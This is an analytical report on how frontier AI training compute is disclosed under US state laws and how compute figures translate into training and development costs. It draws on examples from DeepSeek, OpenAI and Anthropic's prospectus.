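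The Illinois General Assembly used similar wording in the engrossed version of its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates final passage. The signed law keeps the 10^26 definition, and Mondaq's briefing does not list compute among the contents of the law's transparency report. The law also requires annual independent audits from 2028. Under the engrossed text, auditors can see all the materials reasonably necessary for their work, which might include compute records, but their report does not have to state a compute figure. Only companies that already count as large frontier developers have to hire an auditor, so the audit is a poor way to catch a company that wrongly claims to be below the threshold.

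All three states use 10^26 to decide who is covered but let developers keep their actual figures private. In New York, the office must publish a list of large developers that have filed. A company's presence on the list will imply that it has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26, but not whether the run was 1.1 × 10^26 or 5 × 10^26. A company's absence will be even less informative, because it could be below the threshold, have too little revenue or have failed to file. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than a thousandth of the revenue of any company the duty covers.

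Anthropic backed SB 53, and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law. Both companies can comply with the state rules and still keep their training compute secret, which makes their support easier to understand.

### Public figures or confidential ones

The first reason to publish compute figures is that readers can catch errors. Readers could spot the doubtful compute figure in the annex to the European Commission's guidelines because the Commission had printed its inputs. If the calculation had stayed in a confidential file, an official might have relied on it for years. *Trust but Verify* (2026), from the Carnegie think tank, describes SB 53 as a scheme in which companies disclose evidence and public bodies verify it, but companies disclose no figure that those bodies could use to start checking whether a model meets the compute threshold.

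In borderline cases, where a difference of 20 per cent might decide the matter, a regulator with access to chip logs can check a figure better than outsiders, who can hardly verify a published total without its inputs. Outsiders can still check for gross errors by comparing even a bare total with the number of chips a company is known to have, or with similar models. Regulators' access to logs also helps only if they have the staff and legal power to examine them, and in California they have no general duty to do so.

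Researchers also need the figures to test whether compute predicts dangerous capabilities, which is the premise of a compute threshold. The test requires both the compute and the capabilities of the same models. For closed models, researchers often know only the capabilities, and estimating compute from benchmark scores would make the test circular. A regulator could let approved researchers use confidential figures and publish only aggregate results, as statistical agencies do with business data. This would be a real improvement, but with so few companies at the frontier, an aggregate could easily expose a single firm's figure, and other researchers could not repeat the work without the same access.

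Gaps in disclosure also make forecasting harder. If frontier compute kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4's release, the largest training run by September 2026 could have used more than six times as much compute as Grok 4 without appearing in the public record. Legislators deciding whether 10^26 is still a sensible threshold would be working from old data. Estimates of each company's chip capacity would give them only an upper limit on the size of its runs.

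Companies mainly object that rivals can use a compute total to work out other secrets. Suppose a developer reports 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and a rival has guessed from the model's speed and price that it has about 300 billion active parameters. Using the 6ND formula, the rival can divide the total by 1.8 trillion (six times the parameter count) and estimate that the developer used around 28 trillion training tokens. The estimate would be rough, because the total may include post-training and synthetic data, but it would still help the rival decide how much data to buy.

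Rounding removes most of this problem. If the developer published only that the model took from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, the same calculation would give between 5.6 and 56 trillion tokens, a range that a competent rival could already have guessed. The public would still learn roughly how large the run was.

Rounding does less to answer the objection that compute figures help rivals. A very large figure shows competitors what they may have to spend to keep up, and could encourage them to spend it. An unexpectedly small one may be more valuable to them, since it reveals that a better training method exists and is worth looking for. Publishing figures for planned runs would help rivals even more, which is a good reason to keep confidential any advance notices like those the Commerce Department wanted. For finished models, delaying publication helps, because if training compute grows fivefold a year,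 a figure published a year after training would describe a run about a fifth as large as the newest ones. But a delay long enough to protect a developer also makes the figure less useful for forecasting, and an efficient method can still be worth copying after a year.

On balance, the trade-secret argument justifies withholding exact totals and detailed inputs, but not the order of magnitude of the compute used to train a model already on sale. A developer could publish a rounded figure at release and give the regulator the exact one, with the calculation behind it. The rounded figure would be enough for most research and forecasting. It would not let the public check a model close to a threshold, because if the published figure is 10^26, the exact one could be above or below the threshold. People would still have to trust the regulator about those models, which is one reason the regulator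 needs a legal right to the exact figure rather than having to infer it from a company's silence.

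## From a compute figure to the cost of a training run

Turning a compute total into a cost takes two steps. The first works out how long the chips had to run, and the second multiplies that time by the price of an hour on one chip:

chip-seconds = training FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation)

cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

The first line rearranges the hardware method of counting compute to solve for time. An H100 chip working with 16-bit numbers has a peak speed of 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s, so at 40 per cent utilisation it completes about 4 × 10^14 operations a second. At that speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP, the American threshold, takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 70 million chip-hours. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $140 million. Finishing it in 90 days would require about 32,500 chips.

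Doubling the compute or the price of a chip-hour doubles the cost, and doubling the chips' speed or utilisation halves it. If the compute is known, estimates of the cost can differ only because they assume a different chip speed, utilisation or hourly price. The price is usually the hardest of these to find out.

### How much the price and the chip matter

Renting an H100 cost just under $2 an hour in January 2026 and close to $3 by August, according to Silicon Data figures in *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74, while the median of 36 advertised prices was $3.53. The index gives more weight to high-volume rentals, so it is probably the better guide to what a large customer pays. The cloud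 company Nebius raised its H100 list price to $4.50 on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

A newer chip needs fewer hours but costs more per hour. Nvidia's B200 has a peak speed of about 2,250 × 10^12 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, 2.3 times that of the H100. Silicon Data put the B200's rental price at $5.50 to $5.80 an hour in August. Switching to 8-bit numbers doubles the peak speed of either chip. The table applies these figures to the same run of 10^26 FLOP, assuming 40 per cent utilisation throughout.

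| Chip and number format | Chip-hours | Price per chip-hour | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 70 million | $2.00 (illustrative) | $140 million |
| H100, 16-bit | 70 million | $2.74 (completed rentals, October) | $192 million |
| H100, 16-bit | 70 million | $3.53 (advertised median, October) | $248 million |
| H100, 16-bit | 70 million | $4.50 (Nebius list price, October) | $316 million |
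| B200, 16-bit | 31 million | $5.65 (middle of August range) | $174 million |
| B200, 16-bit | 31 million | $8.50 (Nebius list price, October) | $262 million |
| H100, 8-bit | 35 million | $2.74 (completed rentals, October) | $96 million |
| B200, 8-bit | 15 million | $5.65 (middle of August range) | $87 million |

The highest cost is nearly four times the lowest. If utilisation can also be anywhere from 30 to 50 per cent, the range widens to between $70 million and $420 million, a factor of six.

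An older chip can be the cheaper choice. At Silicon Data's January prices, the 16-bit run would have cost just under $140 million on H100s and just under $154 million on B200s. By August, H100 rents had risen faster than B200 rents, and the B200 was cheaper. The comparison also depends on the source of the prices. Silicon Data's figures imply that B200 rents rose by around 15 per cent between January and August. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, using a different provider's data, found a rise of 120 per cent by October. The extra weeks could explain part of the gap, but hardly all of it. S&P Global Energy, which began publishing daily chip-rental prices late in 2026, says costs are difficult to compare because chip generations, providers, types of service and contracts differ.

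### Three prices for one run

Rental prices show what it would cost to repeat a run on rented chips. Leading developers often own their chips, or have a parent company that does, and for them the usual measure is amortised cost. This is the cost of the share of the hardware's useful life that the run uses, plus the cost of electricity.

Suppose an H100 costs $40,000, including its share of the servers and network, and lasts four years. Spreading the price evenly over those roughly 35,000 hours gives $1.14 an hour. If the chip and its cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, power adds 11 cents an hour. The run of 10^26 FLOP then costs about $88 million, less than half its rental cost at October's transaction price.

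Buying the cluster outright would cost far more. At $40,000 each, 32,500 chips come to $1.3 billion. As a rough check, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion. At that rate, the 45 or so megawatts the chips need would cost $1.7 billion, including the building. The purchase price also depends on how quickly the developer wants to finish. With six months instead of three, it would need half as many chips and could spend about $650 million, although the compute, rental cost and amortised cost would stay the same.

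Amortised cost is the portion of the hardware's value that an owner uses up in one run. The rental price is what an outsider would pay to hire the same computing. The purchase price is the capital a developer needs before it can train at this scale on its own machines, so it is the most relevant to whether only a few organisations could ever need a licence.

The amortised figure depends heavily on how long the chips are assumed to last. The run costs about $115 million if they last three years and about $61 million if they last six. Companies and their critics dispute which is right. Rents in 2026 support the longer life. Andreessen Horowitz found that every chip model it tracked was renting for 9 to 143 per cent more than it would if chips lost their value evenly over six years. But a shortage could be keeping those rents high, in which case new supply might lower them.

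Amortised cost also leaves out the income an owner could have earned by renting out its chips. A company that bought H100s in 2023 records the same charge for using them whether the market rent is $2 or $4 an hour, but at $4 it gives up twice as much income for each hour a chip spends on training. During a shortage, the rental price is therefore a better guide to what a run costs, even for a developer that owns its chips.

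At the largest scale, renting chips is hard to distinguish from buying them. A developer is unlikely to get 32,500 chips for three months at an advertised hourly price. IREN, which builds data centres and rents out the chips in them, said it had signed a five-year contract at $22 million a year per megawatt and a shorter one at more than $40 million (Benzinga, *IREN Q1 2027 Earnings Call Transcript*). The five-year customer also agreed to pay about 90 per cent of the cost of the chips in advance, so it needs almost as much money at the start as a buyer would.

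Customers sometimes cannot rent servers even when they offer more than the market price. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000* records a customer in September 2026 who offered 100,000 yuan a month for each H100 server on a three-month rental but could not find any. The top market price was 87,000 yuan.

### How fast the cost has grown

Most estimates of the trend in training costs start from *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024). It prices the final training runs of 45 models, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. For each model, it takes the chip type, chip count and run length from the developer or credible press reports, or estimates them. It then calculates an amortised cost, which includes energy, and a cloud rental cost.

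The amortised cost of the largest runs grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016, with a 90 per cent interval of 2.0 to 2.9 in the 2025 revision of the study. Using rental prices instead gave growth of 2.6-fold a year, but costs about twice as high on average. The growth rate is much more certain than the level of costs, because a method that doubles the cost of every model does not change how fast costs appear to rise.

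Google's models show why the cost level is so uncertain. Google trains on chips of its own design, called TPUs, and had never sold them, so the researchers had no purchase price to use. They estimated that one generation of the chip, the TPU v4, cost about $2,200 to make and that a comparable chip from another company would have sold for about $12,100. They used an intermediate figure of about $5,200. Knowing the exact training compute of a Google model would not have narrowed this more than fivefold range.

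Cottier and colleagues also estimated the full cost of developing GPT-3, Meta's replication of it, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Hardware made up 47 to 67 per cent of the total, research and engineering staff 29 to 49 per cent (including equity) and energy only 2 to 6 per cent. These percentages cover experiments as well as the final run, and the staff figures are rough because the researchers inferred working time from lists of contributors. Hardware for the whole of development cost $4 million for GPT-3 and $90 million for GPT-4. The GPT-4 figure is compatible with Sam Altman's 2023 statement, repeated in CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, that "foundational model training" had cost "much more" than $100 million, though he did not make clear what that included.

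Cottier and colleagues forecast that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, provides a test of the forecast. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or about 350 million H100 hours at 40 per cent utilisation. This would cost $700 million at $2 an hour, or about $440 million on the amortised basis used above. One more year of 2.4-fold growth would take the amortised figure just past $1 billion by the middle of 2026. The forecast therefore looks about right or slightly cautious, but outsiders have too little information about the largest runs of 2026 to confirm it.

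Training costs have grown more slowly than training compute because newer chips perform more operations per dollar. If compute grows fivefold a year and cost grows 2.4-fold, the price of an operation would have to fall by about half each year, though the two trends come from different periods. In 2026, however, chip rents rose. On Andreessen Horowitz's figures, a run on H100s cost 35 per cent more by October than it would have in January. If chips stay scarce, the cost of frontier runs could grow faster than 2.4-fold a year even if compute grows no faster than before. Companies' total spending on compute, a much wider measure, has already been growing faster than that, fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI.

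### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million headline

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually full account of what it took to train its V3 model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a total of 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. DeepSeek used 2,048 of them, which implies about 57 days of training. Assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, DeepSeek put the cost at $5.576 million.

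The headline figure is calculated from measured hours and an assumed rent of $2, so it shows what the training would have cost at that rent, not a recorded payment. The report states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments.

Anyone with the model's parameter and token counts could have predicted DeepSeek's headline cost fairly well. The 6ND formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. At 40 per cent utilisation with 16-bit numbers, that takes 2.3 million chip-hours, which cost $4.6 million at $2 an hour. This is about a sixth less than DeepSeek reported. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) makes a similar check and gets 2.5 million hours and $2.9 million. Its hours are about a tenth below DeepSeek's, but its cost is only about half, mainly because it used a price of about $1.16 an hour.

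DeepSeek's figures also show that the peak speed for 8-bit numbers can be misleading. The company did much of V3's training in that format, but its chips averaged about 3.3 × 10^14 operations a second, which is 33 per cent of their 16-bit peak and 17 per cent of their 8-bit peak. Someone who assumed 40 per cent of the 8-bit peak would have predicted 1.2 million chip-hours, less than half the real number. The 8-bit costs in the table above are therefore best read as lower limits.

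The assumed $2 per chip-hour was reasonable. In September 2026, Shanghai Metals Market put the price of renting an eight-chip H800 server for a year at 69,000 yuan a month. This is about 12 yuan per chip-hour, or $1.70 at 7 yuan to the dollar, which would make the training cost $4.7 million. V3 was cheap to train for a company that already had a cluster of 2,048 chips, but a company that had to buy the chips first would have spent about $82 million on them at the illustrative $40,000 each.

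Many readers took the $5.6 million as a sign that frontier AI had suddenly become very cheap. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeats a claim that V3 cost a fiftieth as much as comparable models, which would put those models at about $280 million each. Llama 3.1 405B is a fairer comparison because Meta published its chip-hours. At the same $2 an hour, its 30.84 million hours would cost $62 million, about eleven times as much as V3, for about eleven times as many operations.

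The two developers got almost the same number of operations out of each chip-hour. V3 was cheaper because it needed far fewer operations, mainly thanks to its mixture-of-experts design. Training a competitive model with so little compute was an achievement, but a reader could have seen most of the savings in the compute figure without knowing any prices.

Investors sold technology stocks in January 2025, after DeepSeek had also released R1, a model built on V3 and trained to work through problems step by step. CTV News attributes the sell-off to concern that the low-cost models could threaten leading companies such as Nvidia. R1's performance presumably alarmed investors as well, so the sell-off does not show how much the $5.6 million figure influenced them.

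### R1 and the $294,000 headline

DeepSeek first disclosed a training cost for R1, $294,000, in September 2025. The figure is in the supplementary material to the peer-reviewed paper in *Nature*, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). An updated version of the preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives the breakdown. DeepSeek used 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, an experimental predecessor, and for about 80 hours to train R1 itself. Creating training data took another 5,000 chip-hours. The total is about 147,000 chip-hours, again priced at $2 each.

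The figure covers more than R1's final training run, because it includes R1-Zero, which helped generate R1's early training data. But it excludes the training of V3, the base model on which R1 was built. Adding V3's training brings the total to 2.9 million chip-hours and $5.9 million, so the figure covers about 5 per cent of the training behind R1. It also excludes DeepSeek's earlier experiments on smaller models, which used A100 chips.

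Some press reports missed that DeepSeek's $294,000 figure covered only one late stage of training. Gizmodo's *We Finally Know How Much It Cost to Train China's Astonishing DeepSeek* presented it as the cost of training the model. ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water* compared it with a 2024 projection by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that building a new model could one day cost more than $100 billion, though that projection covered the entire cost of a model. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* was more careful, and explained that the $294,000 came on top of about $6 million for the base model.

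The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* made the same point and added that outside estimates for V3 ranged from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. Those estimates do not necessarily contradict DeepSeek's $5.6 million, because an analyst who includes the purchase of the cluster, staff or years of experiments would expect a much larger number. The problem is that all of these figures are called "the cost of training".

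### Why chip-hours are more useful than dollars

Several developers of open models, including OpenAI with gpt-oss, publish chip-hours without giving a cost. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists about 6 million H200 hours for Apertus-70B, a Swiss model, but no dollar figure. For MiniMax-M1, a Chinese model, it lists 258,048 H800 hours and $0.53 million for the reinforcement learning stage, or slightly over $2 per chip-hour.

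Readers can multiply a figure in chip-hours by whatever price suits their question. At H100 rental prices, Apertus would cost $12 million at $2 an hour and about $16 million at $2.74. Apertus used H200s, which usually rent for more, and a reader who knows this can correct the estimate. Readers can't adjust a dollar figure in this way if it is all they have, and it goes out of date as rents change. A regulator that wants to know what training costs should therefore ask for the type of chip and the number of chip-hours, and treat any dollar figure as a supplement.

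A compute total is less informative about cost than chip-hours, but it still rules out many estimates. No plausible combination of 2026 chips and prices would bring the cost of a 10^26 FLOP run down to DeepSeek's $5.6 million, or raise the cost of renting the chips to several billion dollars. Compute figures from successive years can also show how quickly costs are rising, if analysts account for the falling price of computing and use the same method throughout.

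The price a developer pays for compute depends on contracts that outsiders seldom see. IREN told investors that it had re-let H100s to a leading AI developer at double the original price. Repeating an earlier training run on those chips at the new price would use the same amount of compute but cost twice as much.

The choice between amortised cost and rent matters for any law triggered by spending, as New York's was under its original $100 million test. By the figures above, a run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s would cost less than $100 million if the law counted amortised cost, and almost $200 million if it counted rent. A threshold in FLOP avoids this problem, but the cost of reaching it changes with the market. Between January and August 2026, the rental cost of a run at the unchanged American threshold rose by up to half.

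## What the training run leaves out of development cost

The price of a final training run, even if accurate, covers only the last step in developing a model. Before that, the developer pays for experiments, including failed ones, to find out which designs, data and training methods work. These costs may appear in a company's accounts, but a report of training compute leaves them out.

### What else a developer pays for

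Much of the remaining cost is also for computing. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an analysis for Epoch AI, lists experiments at various scales, synthetic data generation, tests of ideas before the company commits to a final run, and models that it never releases. To choose a mixture of computer code and ordinary text, for example, a developer might train a dozen small models, then a few larger ones to check that the best mixture still performs best at larger scale, and have no further use for most of them.

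Developers also pay researchers and engineers, buy or license data, and hire people to write and grade sample answers. Evaluation takes staff and computing, because testers run a model many times on each test.

A growing part of research and development (R&D) consists of running existing models. Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was recently doubling about every month. OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower. This use counts as inference, since nobody is training the model at the time, but each company does it partly to build its next model.

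OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs for its released models, including GPT-4.5, accounted for about $500 million of it, or 9.6 per cent. The same calculation gives 22.6 per cent of $141 million for MiniMax and 12.3 per cent of $216 million for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers that listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

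The Chinese companies' R&D totals come from their listing documents, but the costs of their final training runs are estimates. Denain and Wu converted each model's training compute into dollars, assuming a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour and a pre-training utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent. They matched spending to models released a quarter later, because companies pay for training before release. One model can change the result a lot. MiniMax's video-generation model, Hailuo 02, cost between $5 million and $51 million to train, and leaving the Hailuo models out of the final runs cuts those runs' share of MiniMax's R&D spending to 12.2 per cent. That figure is somewhat too low, because the R&D total still includes whatever MiniMax spent on Hailuo research.

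The final runs' shares of operations are probably higher than these shares of spending, because chips perform fewer operations per hour in experiments, which involve more waiting, debugging and failed jobs.

A company behind the frontier can copy what worked for the leaders, so one would expect it to need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of its budget on final runs. MiniMax fits that expectation, but Z.ai does not. Three companies are too few to settle the question, and Denain and Wu don't draw a conclusion from them. The estimates do suggest that final runs took a minority of R&D compute spending at all three companies, one of which spent billions and the other two a few hundred million or less.

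### Anthropic's prospectus

The fullest public account of a frontier developer's costs is the prospectus Anthropic filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026 for its initial public offering. In it, Anthropic reports spending $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as much as a year earlier. The table combines figures from the filing with estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

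| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | Anthropic |
| Compute and infrastructure for all uses | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | Anthropic |
| Serving customers (cost of revenue) | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | Anthropic |
| Free access to Claude | At most $0.12 billion | At most $0.64 billion | Tom's Hardware |
| Training, research and internal use | At least $1.20 billion | At least $5.93 billion | Tom's Hardware |

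The $5.93 billion is the computing bill minus the cost of serving customers and the highest plausible cost of free access. This calculation treats the whole cost of revenue as computing. If the cost of revenue also includes other expenses, such as customer support, more of the computing went to research than estimated.

The estimate also depends on how Anthropic splits the cost of its chips between training, research and serving, which outsiders cannot check because the company runs its chips as a single pool and does not disclose the split. Suppose a cluster costs $100 million a month, and customers use 30 per cent of its time, researchers use 50 per cent, and the remaining 20 per cent is idle. Serving costs $30 million if the company charges the idle time to research, but $50 million if it treats the idle chips as a reserve for busy periods and charges them to serving. Anthropic describes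 itself as short of compute, so it probably has little idle time to assign, but it would still have to decide, for example, whether research on making Claude cheaper to run counts as serving.

Even with this uncertainty, the cost of training, research and internal use clearly grew faster than the cost of serving. The estimate for it rose about fivefold, while serving cost 2.3 times as much as a year earlier. Part of the reason may be that Anthropic could not serve all its customers, which held serving costs down.

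The filing also shows a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, but about $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge rather than money spent on building AI or anything else. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* explains that Anthropic had issued notes that investors can exchange for shares, and the value of what it owed them rose with the company's value. Anthropic's operating loss, which leaves out the charge, was $693 million.

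An amended filing of 2 November added unaudited third-quarter results. Anthropic spent $18.81 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of the year, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*. Subtracting first-half spending leaves $9.86 billion for the third quarter, more than Anthropic spent in the previous six months.

About half of the third-quarter bill, $5.0 billion, was for compute under short-term commitments. Anthropic said this compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The doubling of the quarterly bill therefore overstates the growth in Anthropic's computing. Outsiders cannot correct for this precisely because Anthropic does not publish how much capacity it uses or how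 it divides its work among Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips.

### Correcting the figures for 2025

Until figures from Anthropic's draft prospectus were reported, estimates of its spending relied on press reports. Epoch AI broke down the company's 2025 costs using reporting by *The Information*, a technology news site, and broke down MiniMax's and Z.ai's costs using their listing documents. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* later gave two totals from the draft prospectus, which can be used to partly correct the Anthropic breakdown. The table shows amounts in millions of dollars, with shares of total expenses in brackets.

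| | Anthropic 2025, Epoch AI | Anthropic 2025, draft prospectus | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 4,100 (42%) | – | 142 (45%) | 183 (59%) |
| Compute for serving | 2,700 (28%) | – | 38 (12%) | 9 (3%) |
| All compute | 6,800 (70%) | 7,330 (58%) | 180 (57%) | 192 (62%) |
| Staff and other costs | 2,900 (30%) | 5,320 (42%) | 134 (43%) | 120 (38%) |
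| Total expenses | 9,700 | 12,650 | 314 | 312 |

Epoch AI underestimated the computing bill by only about 7 per cent, but the other costs were nearly twice its estimate. One likely reason is that it worked back from a projected loss that left out depreciation and perhaps other non-cash charges. Press reports can therefore give a good idea of what a company spends on computing and still badly understate its total costs.

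The corrected figures put compute at 58 per cent of Anthropic's expenses, down from 70 per cent in the old figures and close to the share at MiniMax and Z.ai. Staff and other costs are therefore too large to leave out of an estimate of development cost, though some of them have little to do with development. For instance, the fees Anthropic paid to partners, including the cloud companies that resell Claude, rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026.

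Reuters' two totals do not show how Anthropic's 2025 compute spending was split between R&D and serving. If Epoch AI's estimate for serving was right, R&D compute cost about $4.6 billion, and if its estimate for R&D was right, serving cost about $3.2 billion. Tom's Hardware's figures for the first half of 2025 put serving at no more than 44 per cent of compute, consistent with the 40 per cent that Epoch AI's estimates imply for the year.

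Epoch AI's breakdown puts MiniMax's R&D compute spending at $142 million for nine months, while Denain and Wu put it at $141 million for a twelve-month period that includes the same nine months. The two figures can hardly both be right. If the nine-month figure is right and MiniMax spent at the same rate in the quarter before, the twelve-month total would be about $190 million, and the share going to final runs would fall from 22.6 to about 17 per cent. MiniMax would then look less different from the other two companies.

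### How much of the bill one run could explain

Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. A 10^26 FLOP run would cost $140 million at $2 per chip-hour, or about 2.4 per cent of that spending. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the estimated size of xAI's Grok 4, would cost $700 million, or 12 per cent. At October's price for completed rentals, $2.74 an hour, the shares would be 3 and 16 per cent.

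Neither ratio describes an actual Anthropic model, because Anthropic has not published its models' training compute and outsiders do not know what it pays for the several kinds of chip it trains on. Some of the first half's spending also went on models that Anthropic released later, and it could have completed several final runs in those six months. Three runs of 10^26 FLOP would have taken 7 per cent of the total, compared with 2.4 per cent for one.

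If final runs took the same share of Anthropic's $5.93 billion bill for the half-year as Denain and Wu found elsewhere, from 9.6 to 22.6 per cent, they would have cost between $570 million and $1.34 billion. At $2 per chip-hour, that would buy between 4 × 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP. This range covers all of the half-year's final runs together, and it assumes that a ratio from other companies and earlier years applies to Anthropic in 2026. It may not, especially if running Claude internally now takes up much of the research budget. Since the same bill is compatible with final runs of very different sizes, a regulator cannot tell from the bill whether any single model passed a compute threshold.

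Dividing the cost of the whole research programme among individual models would not work well. An experiment that improves the training data may benefit the next three models, and the company may use what it learns from a failed run for years. Suppose a developer spends $4 billion on research and releases two large models and six small ones. It could assign $500 million to each model, or divide the cost by training compute, which would put nearly all of it on the large ones. Accountants face the same problem whenever several products share a cost, and there is no single correct way to divide it.

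### Capacity bought ahead of need

A developer also has to reserve chips long before it knows how many it will need. Anthropic's amended prospectus lists about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, almost all for compute and infrastructure. About $69.8 billion of that falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. That $69.8 billion is nearly 1.8 times what Anthropic would spend on compute in a year at its third-quarter rate.

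Adding the $895.4 billion to the cost of developing Claude would overstate it, because the contracts run for up to two decades and cover computing for customers as well as research. Anthropic records the expense only as the capacity becomes available. It must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum amounts whether or not it uses the capacity, but it can leave its SpaceXAI contract, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027.

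Misjudging how much computing capacity it will need adds to a company's development costs. A company that reserves too little has to buy more at short notice, as Anthropic did in the third quarter, while one that reserves too much pays for idle chips. If a fifth of a developer's chips are idle, each hour of useful computing costs 25 per cent more than the contract price. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in early 2026 that buying for tenfold annual growth and getting fivefold growth could bankrupt a company. A training compute figure does not reflect this risk because it counts only the operations that took place.

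### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI's 2025 models show that a company's final training runs can shrink while its spending grows. GPT-5, released in August, probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, released in February. OpenAI has published neither figure, so this is an inference by outsiders, including Epoch AI. OpenAI also charged developers far less for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which suggests that GPT-5 is a smaller model.

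The likely explanation is that extra compute began to improve models more when used for reinforcement learning than for pre-training. With GPT-4.5, OpenAI tried to get a better model mainly by pre-training a larger one. By then, it had found that reinforcement learning could greatly improve a model's reasoning with a small fraction of the compute that pre-training used. It made sense to apply much more reinforcement learning to a smaller model, which would also be faster and cheaper to serve. But reinforcement learning needs suitable tasks and reliable ways to score the answers, so OpenAI probably could not expand it fast enough to make up for the smaller pre-training run.

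Suppose a hypothetical model uses 3 × 10^26 FLOP for pre-training and 1 per cent of that for reinforcement learning. Its successor uses 1 × 10^26 FLOP for pre-training and 0.5 × 10^26 for reinforcement learning. The successor uses about 17 times as much compute for reinforcement learning, but only about half as much in total.

The successor's training cost falls by less than half. Much of reinforcement learning consists of generating attempts, which uses chips less efficiently than pre-training. Denain and Wu assume that reinforcement learning achieves a utilisation of 5 to 20 per cent in their main text and 1 to 10 per cent in their appendix, both well below their range for pre-training. If it achieves half the utilisation of pre-training, each operation costs twice as much. At $140 million per 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, the older model would cost about $428 million and its successor $280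 million, a fall of about a third. If OpenAI had to spend another $200 million on experiments to make the new method work, the successor would cost more to develop than the older model.

OpenAI's data-centre capacity grew over the same period, from 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 1.9 a year later, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The company spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, according to press reports, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Much of this computing serves customers, so not all of the spending is development cost. But anyone who estimated OpenAI's costs from the training compute of its flagship models would have concluded that its costs fell in 2025.

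Training compute still gives a lower limit on cost. But a smaller compute figure for a developer's next model does not show that development has become cheaper, because the developer may have shifted spending to experiments, synthetic data or less efficient kinds of training.

### What accounts and compute reports each leave out

Company accounts give the cost of a whole programme over a fixed period, but usually do not divide it among models. A compute report describes one model's training, leaving out the research that made it possible and the price the developer paid.

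Few frontier developers publish audited annual accounts that show what their AI work costs. Anthropic published its costs because it wanted to sell shares, and OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027. Google and Meta publish accounts, but these cover advertising and many other businesses as well as frontier AI. Epoch AI could only guess that each company's frontier laboratory uses about half of the company's computing.

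A developer's accounts may also leave out computing that someone else pays for. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run some developers' models on their own machines and share the revenue. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* calls it debatable whether this computing belongs in the developer's computing total, since the developer may be unable to switch it to research. Epoch AI's rough estimate is that including it would raise Anthropic's total by about a quarter. This would make serving models to customers look more expensive but wouldn't change the cost of developing them.

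Denain and Wu could calculate the share of final runs at MiniMax and Z.ai because both companies had published their accounts and enough information about most of their models to estimate the compute. Outsiders now have Anthropic's accounts but lack compute figures for its models. They do have the compute figure for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but they don't know how much the research behind it cost.

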